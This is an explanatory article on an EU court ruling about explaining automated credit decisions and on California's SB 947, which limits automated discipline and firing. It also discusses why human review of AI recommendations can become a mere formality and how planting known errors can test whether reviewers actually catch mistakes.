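In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, because she had to understand the explanation to contest the decision. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interests against the individual's.

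California's law is narrower and covers discipline and firing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate the decision or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

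When an employer relies primarily on such a system, it must tell the worker so in writing and give the name or details of a person to contact. The worker can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. In a legal case about the human review requirement, once someone proves that the employer used such a system, the employer must show that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

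National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to define it. The drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators weakened the bill. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages and get a copy of the last 12 months of data. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and gives workers only a description of the data.

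Another weakness of the corroboration rule is that the reviewer may use the same data as the system. If a faulty door sensor recorded a worker as absent, a manager who rereads the attendance log will find the same absence and may take it for confirmation. The law permits this mistake, which is called correlation neglect. A manager who asked the worker's colleagues would be much more likely to discover that the record was wrong.

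### When human review is only a formality

Critics of these laws object that a person can approve an automated decision without reviewing it. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. She will find few errors, but her signature lets her employer claim that a human made the decision. Wharton warns that requiring human review without rethinking pay and accountability can create an illusion of control.

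Review can be more than a formality if reviewers have the authority to change decisions and enough time to examine them. European privacy regulators similarly say in their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But a reviewer with both authority and competence can still approve everything, so employers also have to measure how well reviewers do the job.

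How often a reviewer overrides an AI system isn't a good measure of how well she catches its errors. A reviewer who overrides 1% of recommendations may be catching every mistake of an excellent AI, or she may be barely looking. Planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many she catches can distinguish the two cases.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden in ordinary cases | 1% | 1% |
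| Planted errors caught | 80% | 5% |
| Correct recommendations wrongly rejected in test cases | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Reviewer B's work is a formality, although her ordinary record looks the same as Reviewer A's. The last row is necessary because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. If giving Reviewer B ten minutes per case improves her results, she needed more time. Otherwise, the employer should look at her training, her incentives and what happens to people who override the system.

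The EU and California laws described here don't require employers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. A bank could still test whether its loan officer actually checks his files by planting a shop's old address in one of them and seeing whether he notices that the shop has moved.
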